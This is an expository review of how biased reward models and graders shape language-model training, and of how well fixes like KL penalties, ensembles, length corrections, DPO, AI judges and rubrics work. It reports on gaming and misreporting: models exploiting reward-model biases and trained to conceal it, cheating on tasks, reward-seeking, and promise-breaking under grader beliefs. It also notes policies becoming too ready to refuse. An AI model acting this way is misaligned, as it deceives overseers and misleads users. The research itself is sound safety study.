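Some trained habits change what a model claims as well as how it sounds. In an experiment described by Wu and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than before. The models also agreed more often with false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the change.

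Warmth and agreement often go together in human conversation, so it is not surprising that a model that learns one also learns the other. Goblins and playfulness are similarly connected. It would be more surprising if a model learned something general about rewards from a few examples of what earns them, and then applied it to behaviour that nobody had rewarded.

### A model that learned to exploit reward models

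Marks and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, built a model to behave in this way as a test case for auditors, and four teams later tried to work out what was wrong with it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how the model was made and repeat the process with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Training began with synthetic documents, which a language model had written to convey particular facts. They described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations or contain numbers with unnecessary decimal places. This stage taught the model about the biases but did not reward it for acting on them.

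In the next stage, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and counted how many of the biases each response catered to. They used direct preference optimisation to make responses with high counts more likely than those with low counts. They left out five of the biases and removed every example in which one of the five could have played a part. Then they tested the model on 100 prompts for each of these five biases and for each of five it had been trained on.

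After the preference training, the model catered to both groups more often than before. It had therefore applied what it learned from the documents about reward models to cases where it had never been rewarded for doing so. A version trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses did not generalise to the five held-out biases. Direct preference optimisation also uses the low-scoring responses, and the contrast may have made the common pattern easier to learn, though the researchers did not test why the two methods differed.

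One feature of the model's internal activity was also a sign of a shared mechanism. It appeared when the model recommended films, when it added decimal places and when it read the documents about the biases. But it was also active on text about chemistry and machine learning, so it was not specific to this behaviour.

A further stage trained the model to conceal what it was doing. This matched another of the supposed biases, which was against answers that admit to flaws in RLHF. Automated questioning often got the model to explain its behaviour before this stage, but almost never did afterwards.

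The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation is possible in a large language model, but not how often it happens by accident. The researchers supplied the descriptions of the biases, and the score was a count of how many a response exploited, so the experiment didn't use an ordinary preference model. The goblin case doesn't require this kind of generalisation, because ChatGPT could have picked up a rewarded figure of speech without any information about the signal that rewarded it.

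### Learning to cheat on tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks, earning high scores without doing what they required. The model then misbehaved in other ways, on prompts unlike those used in training. Zhao and colleagues add that the cheating itself could persist even when system prompts explicitly forbade it. The scores came from graders that check whether a task is complete, not from a model of people's preferences, so the result doesn't mean that a reward model that scores long answers too highly will make a chatbot malicious.

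Cheating doesn't always spread far. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding tasks, but only slightly on two other tests.

One explanation for the wider effects is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines a reward-seeking model as one that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which a model can do out of fixed habit without considering the grader.

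### Testing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. A model that follows the grader then behaves exactly like one that follows its developers. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two kinds of model apart by giving models false beliefs.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards a certain way of writing code and that users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these claims. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents said the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader ahead of the users. The researchers needed both claims because a model trained only on what the grader rewards might infer that users prefer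 the same style. They ran the same test with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and with an invented European law as a control.

To check the method, they trained one model to please the users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified which of the three a model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The preference for the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

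Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Point in training | Believed that the grader rewards completing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
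|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise at about the same high rate before reading any of the documents, so the planted beliefs did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, but its honesty then depended on what it believed about the grader and might not last if that belief changed.

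Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, copies with opposite beliefs differed by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

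Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading. Such awareness is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, because a model can represent what a grader rewards without acting on it.

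The o3 results come from unfinished copies of one model, and the researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. The results also concern coding, where the supposed grader is an automatic process that scores programs. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to rewards in conversation, but they did not test this. The same method could show whether such a chatbot flatters people more when it believes that a reward model rewards flattery and that users dislike it.

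## What corrects a biased reward model, and at what cost?

Developers can limit how far a policy follows a faulty score, or they can repair the reward model. Limiting the policy also limits what it learns from the accurate parts of the score. Repairs to the reward model are more precise, but most address one known bias, and the policy may then learn to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution".

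### Holding the policy back

A stronger KL penalty slows the spread of good habits as well as bad ones. Suppose that a reward model gives an undeserved bonus of 0.3 to a verbal tic and a deserved bonus of 0.3 to worked examples. The formula for the best policy then gives these frequencies:

| | Before training | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with the tic | 0.2% | 45% | 3.9% |
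| Responses with a worked example | 10% | 98% | 69% |

Doubling β keeps the tic fairly rare but loses about a third of the increase in worked examples. This works here mainly because the tic was so rare at the start. If the undeserved bonus went to something already common, such as long answers, the penalty would limit that behaviour no more than it limits worked examples.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty keeps responses close to the reward model's training data only if that data came from the reference model, and it usually came from other models.

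The best penalty strength also depends on the labels. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Ye and colleagues (2025) of direct preference optimisation with unreliable feedback, in which a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation also kept the policy from unlearning mistakes from supervised fine-tuning.

Early stopping involves much the same trade-off, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as ending training sooner. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising after quality has started to fall. Developers need a separate measure of quality, such as human judgments or a second reward model, though a second reward model may reveal the decline too late. Bai and colleagues used one in 2022 to find the point where gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that both models came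 from base models with the same pretraining data. The two probably shared some errors, so the real decline may have been worse than the measured one.

Researchers can keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes by collecting new comparisons of the policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues got better summaries of Reddit posts this way. This requires a continuing supply of human judgments, and the new labels still repeat the labellers' mistakes.

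### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If one member overrates a response and the others don't, the combined score will be closer to the truth. Suppose that five members agree about everything except a tic, to which one of them gives a bonus of 0.5. With β = 0.05, the way of combining the scores makes a large difference:

| Score used in training | Bonus for the tic | Effect on the odds of the tic |
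|---|---|---|
| The faulty member alone | 0.5 | Multiplied by 22,026 |
| Mean of the five | 0.1 | Multiplied by 7.4 |
| Median | 0 | None |
| Lowest score | 0 | None |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.1 | Divided by 7.4 |

If all five members give the tic a bonus of 0.3, every method in the table keeps the full bonus, and the odds of the tic grow 403-fold.

Taking the median or the lowest score also requires the members to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not set. If one member's scores for a prompt are all far below the others', it will always supply the lowest score and the other four will have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the chosen and rejected scores towards zero.

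They then tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model, changing only the random seed, and repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. On comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

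Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so ensembles of models from separate pretraining runs did better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning. Both did better than a single reward model. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than the other ways of combining scores, although it looks safe in the example above.

None of the ensembles removed errors that all their reward models shared. Policies wrote summaries that were too long when trained for summary quality and too short when trained for factual accuracy. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Coste and colleagues (2023) had concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking effectively, but their preference labels were synthetic, so their test left out any bias that human labellers would have passed on to every reward model.

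A more recent test had a similar result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models evaluated a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, as it had with one evaluator. But the worst-case approach of Coste and colleagues is still in use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to policies trained without a separate reward model. It gives several implied scores a common zero point, then takes the lowest.

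An ensemble of five reward models scores every response five times, and pretraining five networks takes far more compute than fine-tuning one network five times. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs that need less compute. The members can share one network and have separate output layers, or each can add its own small set of trainable weights to the shared network (LoRA). In a comparison the paper cites, the LoRA version protected better against reward hacking. In both designs, all the members start from the same pretrained network and can inherit its errors.

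### Averaging the weights

Ramé and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, a method known as WARM. The result is a single network, so scoring a response costs no more than usual. If the members differ only in their output layers, the two kinds of average are identical. With M members, output weights w₁ to w_M and a shared vector h for the response,

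[(w₁ + … + w_M) / M] · h = (w₁ · h + … + w_M · h) / M.

For deeper layers this equality no longer holds, and the averaged network works well only if the members' weights are similar to begin with.

*PIRA* (2025), which proposes a different remedy, says weight averaging makes scores more stable on responses unlike the training data. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had applied it only to reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Errors from pretraining would therefore remain in the average, as would errors in the preference labels.

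### Separating length from quality

In a method called ODIN, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model two outputs. They trained one to correlate with response length and the other, the quality output, not to. They then discarded the length output and used the quality output to train policies. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this method reduced the quality output's correlation with length to nearly zero and mostly preserved the reward model's accuracy. The resulting policies also scored higher than ordinary ones that wrote responses of the same length.

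Later tests were less favourable. When Bu and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on the WebGPT comparisons dataset, the ODIN policy won 28% of the time against an ordinary policy and lost 31%. Its answers averaged 206 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy. Bu and colleagues compared the policies after the same number of training steps, whereas Chen and colleagues had compared them at equal length, so the two results don't contradict each other. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ODIN lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 19.0% to 12.2%. Their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

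Removing length from the reward can be a mistake because some questions need a long answer. Bu and colleagues found that both ODIN and balancing the training data by length made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer response, their failure rate more than doubled. Bu and colleagues' own method adds the length score back, with a weight that depends on the prompt. It won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens.

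### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model that has already finished training. Just before the output layer, the network represents a response as a vector h with hundreds or thousands of entries. To find the direction in which this vector moves when a response gets longer, they average the vectors of padded correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1. With this direction written as p, the repaired vector is

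h_repaired = h − α · (p · h) · p.

The product p · h measures how far the vector extends along p, and α sets how much of that to remove. With α = 1, nothing remains in that direction. If the output layer computes the score as w · h, the repair changes the score to

w · h − α · (p · h) · (w · p).

It therefore has no effect on a reward model whose output layer ignores the direction, because w · p is then zero.

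For example, let w be (0.5, 1) and p be (1, 0). A concise answer with the vector (1, 2) scores 2.5, and a padded one with the vector (3, 2) scores 3.5. With α = 1, both score 2. With α = 0.5, they score 2.25 and 2.75, which halves the gap. The correction also removes anything else the network represents along p, including useful information.

In the mathematics test, the repair reduced the gap between padded and concise answers without making the reward models less accurate on concise ones. It worked for the old OpenAssistant model, which favours long answers, and for the newer ones that penalise padding. On RewardBench 2, the average accuracy of the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair. It stayed at 70.1% when the direction for hedging was removed, and fell to 69.3% when the directions for length, hedging and answer position were removed together. Fein and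 colleagues could rule out an average loss of 5 points or more, but that is a lenient standard, since the top five models on the leaderboard were about 5 points apart.

They also used the repaired reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. Average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by no more than 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, responses picked with the repaired version beat those picked with the original for four of the five reward models, but for the Ai2 model they won 46.2% of the time.

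The repair needs adjusting for each model and sometimes for each kind of prompt. Fein and colleagues estimated a new length direction for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from mathematics. They also tried to make the reward models favour stated confidence only where it was justified. At full strength, this raised the correlation between the preferred confidence label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The method couldn't reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement with users who were right. They did not train policies on the repaired scores.

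### A correction that passes its own test

Huang and colleagues (2025) correct for length without changing the network, by fitting a smooth curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracting it from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this to the same five reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

But best-of-n sampling and RLHF compare responses to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation between length and reward rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics it rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. This can happen when some prompts call for long answers that also score well. The overall correlation then partly reflects differences between prompts, so subtracting it penalises longer answers to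 a prompt even where the reward model had not favoured them.

The changes in quality were small, and Lamparth and colleagues used the method's default strength without tuning it. Huang and colleagues had reported better results in their own tests, where policies trained on the corrected scores gained about 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate.

### What a length penalty did to a trained policy

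The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a correction can cause a new problem. They trained four copies, with different random seeds, at each setting of λ, the number of points deducted per 100 tokens. The table gives the averages.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
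| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the penalty, accuracy on open questions fell and the policy's confidence rose, but a developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The policy's confidence also became less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

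Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to a link between length and confidence. Hedging makes an answer longer, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. When each token is penalized, removing a hedge both reduces the penalty and raises the reward model's score.

The figures support only part of this explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with λ = 8. Of the 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The penalty clearly did harm, because the runs without it showed none. It is less clear that the policy replaced one bias with another, since a severe penalty might damage factual answers in some other way. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence had grown among the trained policy's responses, or whether the policy refused more questions.

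The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% range for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to be statistically reliable. The experiment covered one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Miao and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they used a length penalty with three other models. Quality still declined late in training, and the policies became too ready to refuse requests. But the researchers gave only examples of the refusals and did not measure whether the penalty had made them more common.

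### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't tell from such a test whether the correction removed a bias or just moved it elsewhere. In their proof, each response has three traits, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum.

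Suppose that the traits follow a normal distribution with variance 1 among the reference model's responses. The best policy under the RLHF objective then shifts the average of each trait by

covariance of the trait with the score / β.

Removing length from the score therefore changes the average of each trait by

−covariance of the trait with length / β.

This depends on how the traits are correlated in the reference model's responses, and they may be correlated differently in a fixed test set. The table gives four possible reference models, with β = 1. The correlation between length and confidence has the opposite sign from the one in the proof, to match the experiment above.

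| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias cured |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias displaced |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Useful information lost |

The test responses, their scores and their true quality are the same in all four cases, so no test on them can distinguish the cases, even one that uses the true quality of each response. Adding more test responses of the same kind, or measuring more of their features, does not help.

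The proof applies only when the test responses don't come from the reference model. If they do, and β is known, developers can estimate the outcome by weighting each response by e^(r/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy mostly writes responses that the reference model almost never produces.

The proof also doesn't show how often fixed tests mislead developers in practice. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimised a policy against each. Lamparth and colleagues report that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of PPO. Fixed tests are informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

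### What developers would have to measure

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none of the papers reported enough evidence to show a cure. Five methods reduced quality in at least one setting. For two of these five, the evidence came from the researchers' own retests, including one of the activation repair that Fein and Lamparth had helped to develop. Another twelve methods improved the trained policy or the selected responses, but their papers didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The papers on the remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the effect on the policy's quality. Some of the 25 methods in these last two groups may well have worked, but their papers don't report enough to tell.

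The main recommendation is to test how the corrected reward model affects a policy's responses. Developers can run best-of-n or a short period of PPO or GRPO, then measure the responses' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should be independent of the reward model, since a judge with the same preferences would miss the same faults. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in their framework, developers can distinguish the four outcomes in the table by measuring true quality and all the relevant features of the policy's responses before and after the correction.

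They also advise using at least two starting policies from different model families, because the outcome depends on the reference model. Developers should report how much the scores vary before and after the correction. Smaller gaps between scores have the same effect as a larger β, so an apparent improvement may come only from the policy changing less.

When quality falls after a correction, one suggested test is to apply the same correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves on the uncorrected reward model, the original correction was too strong, and if none does, the correction removed information that the reward model needed. These tests require additional training runs and cover only the features that someone chose to measure.

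### Ordinary bugs or a structural limit?

One view is that biases in reward models are like software bugs, and that developers can find and fix them with better audits. The strongest evidence for this view is that some repairs have worked. For example, Movva and colleagues greatly improved a reward model's judgments about safety by reversing 1,000 labels.

Audits are also getting better at finding unsuspected biases. Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search on the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used for training. The search proposed 17 attributes, and the reward model scored 10 of them favourably although a separate language model rated them unfavourably. They included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may not learn every bias in its reward model.

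The opposing view is that comparisons can't fully determine what people want. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) among the sources for this argument. Many different scoring rules can fit the same choices. Suppose that, in every training pair, the better response is also longer, and that the difference in length, in suitable units, equals the difference in quality. Then the rule

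score = a · quality + (1 − a) · length

predicts the same choices whatever the value of a. More comparisons of the same kind won't reveal which value is right, yet a policy trained with a = 0 would learn only to write longer answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that this happens in practice. Their 25 reward models fitted the comparisons about equally well but scored the responses that training or best-of-n favoured differently from one another. Features of responses are also connected, which makes it hard to correct one alone. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people describing a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others. A length penalty could therefore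 encourage flattery in such conversations, although in the training experiment it had no reliable effect on how often the policy gave in to a user.

Developers can resolve any given ambiguity by collecting pairs in which each answer has only one of the two features, such as long bad answers and short good ones. This favours the first view for biases that someone has identified. But developers have to know which features to separate, and a language model's responses can differ in more ways than anyone can list. The structural argument therefore convincingly explains why no audit can guarantee an unbiased reward model, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors must be serious. Lamparth and colleagues corrected one bias once, so their experiment leaves open whether repeated testing and correction would reduce the total harm or keep moving it from one feature to another.

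## Do AI judges, rubrics and checkable answers avoid the problem?

Developers can do without a reward model trained on human comparisons, but the alternatives also have errors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy still learns the raters' biases. AI judges replace the raters but also favour certain kinds of answer. Written rubrics state what to reward but are incomplete. Automatic checks depend least on personal taste, but they work only where a program can verify the answer.

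### The reward implied by a policy

RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons, then looks for the policy that does best under it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two steps. They took the formula for the best policy, π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and solved it for the score:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

r(A) − r(B) = β · log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B) / π_ref(B)).

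Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the second line. A policy therefore implies a score for each response, which depends on how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference model. DPO puts the gap between two implied scores into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy's weights until the gaps predict people's choices.

Small preferences grow as much as they do in RLHF. With β = 0.1, a policy that predicts a 69% preference for response A over response B must multiply the odds of producing A rather than B by about 3,000.

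With DPO, developers don't have to match a reward model to a policy, and the policy doesn't write new responses during training that a reward model might overrate. But the loss constrains only the relative probability of the two responses in each pair, so training can make both less likely and shift probability to responses that nobody compared.

### DPO still learns biases and overoptimises

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As the policies moved away from the reference model, the share of their summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the training data. A penalty on length didn't prevent the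 decline. For DPO, how accurately a policy's implied scores predicted people's choices had little relation to the quality of its summaries, so developers could not have used that accuracy to find the best policy.

The bias towards length can also be hard to see in the training data. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which DPO's implied scores correlated only weakly with response length on the training comparisons but substantially on responses the trained policy wrote.

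Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, found the same bias with newer models. They used DPO to train a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion on comparisons by 227 human raters. Answers became an average of 96 tokens longer in the Qwen model and 68 in the Llama model. The raters favoured formatted answers about as strongly as long ones, yet DPO increased formatting too little to distinguish from chance. The strength of a bias in the labels therefore doesn't determine how far a model will adopt it.

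In another experiment, the researchers introduced a bias deliberately. Every response ended with a signature, and 60 simulated raters tended to prefer names associated with women and with Black people. DPO raised the probability that the policies used the favoured names from about half to between 96% and 99%.

Their correction adds a term for the raters' bias to the score gap whenever only one of the two responses has the feature. This term can then account for some of the choices that would otherwise train the model to produce the feature more often. The correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names and about half of the extra length.

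Developers can't tell from the votes how much of a shared preference is bias, because the predicted choices stay the same if every rater's estimated bias rises by 0.5 and the feature's contribution to the score falls by 0.5. They have to decide how common the feature should be, and the method corrects only the features they list. Ferrara and colleagues also tested an older correction for length at its published strength. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but after adjusting for length, 70% of them contained formatting, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. This supports Lamparth and colleagues' account of bias substitution.

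### Letting a language model judge

With AI feedback, a language model compares responses in place of human raters. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model compares them according to a fixed list of principles written by people, and its choices train a reward model for harmlessness. This makes labels much cheaper and gives them all the same stated aim, whereas human raters may each have a different one.

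DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describes a later version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To build training data for a helpfulness reward model, the company had its DeepSeek-V3 model compare pairs of responses. The model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the results. The company discarded pairs without a clear winner and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the data, which left 66,000 pairs.

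A generative reward model is a language model that judges responses during training. It reads the prompt and one or more responses, usually writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict or grade, which developers turn into a reward, for instance 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The reasoning lets the judge work through a calculation before deciding, and developers can read it. But the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues showed that reasoning doesn't guarantee a better policy.

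### Position, length and the judge's own style

An AI judge that compares two responses may favour the one shown first. An ordinary reward model can't make this error, because it scores each response separately. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that, for the same reason, five of the nine tests in CALM, a set of bias tests for AI judges, don't apply to reward models.

Position bias is fairly easy to reduce. If a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, judging every pair in both orders makes each response win half the time on average. Randomising the order is less thorough. If DeepSeek drew the order independently for each of its four judgments, one pair in eight had the same order all four times. But the remaining errors favour no particular kind of response, so they add noise to the labels and don't train a habit into the policy.

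Swapping the order of the responses doesn't cancel length bias, because a judge that tends to prefer the longer response will do so in either order. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that when GPT-4o chose the preferred responses for DPO, the trained model's answers were about 200 characters longer than when the preferred response always came from the larger of two models. The paper gives GPT-4o's bias towards longer responses as a likely reason. Choosing by model size can also favour length. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion weights wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with a 0.6-billion-weight version, and the median difference was 510 characters.

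Judges also tend to prefer their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports this for judges that can assess images as well as text. The order of responses affected some of these judges much more than others, and wordiness affected the judges even more than order did. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), judges can also prefer the writing of related models. If developers train a policy with a judge from the same family, the judge may reward the style the two models share.

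This last bias is hard to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Comparing its verdicts with those of people or unrelated judges on the same pairs would help tell bias from quality. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists typical ranges of 5% to 15% for position, 10% to 20% for length and 10% to 25% for a model's own family. These are only a rough guide, because biases differ between judges and tasks.

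### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the usual score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

A rubric states what earns points, whereas a comparison doesn't record why a response won. Developers can therefore see which criteria a policy has met, and a long answer gets no credit for length alone.

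Adding up rubric points can still reward the wrong answer. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric gives 4 points for advice to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six background facts. An answer with all six facts but no mention of an ambulance scores 0.6, while one that only advises calling an ambulance scores 0.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a way for policies to exploit rubrics. One remedy is to group criteria, so that an answer earns the group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

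### Better rubric scores, worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on such scores. The researchers used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on medical and science questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, applied them in others. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the results.

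| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the three models before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that all three models rejected | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −1.65 | −0.95 | −0.31 |

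The second row covers criteria that the training judge had not credited at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. A growing share of the apparent progress was false with the weak judge, while the share with the strong judge stayed lower and showed no upward trend. The judges made similar mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely covered the right topic.

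The last row shows a different problem that a more accurate judge doesn't solve. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding answers for what they included. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that an answer avoided something. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

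This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the balance of the rubrics. All the judges of quality were language models, and each condition had only one training run. The usual AI preference for longer answers can't explain why the judges chose the original model, since its answers were shorter. However, the judges also had to rate conciseness, which may have made them stricter about length in their overall ratings.

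Developers can detect some of this without expensive judges. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood stopped rising within 100 training steps of when the three models' rubric scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising.

Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes each one harder to exploit but can't add criteria the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

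### Answers that a program can check

A program can compare the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on code the policy has written. Flattery, confident wording and bold type do not raise the score on such a check.

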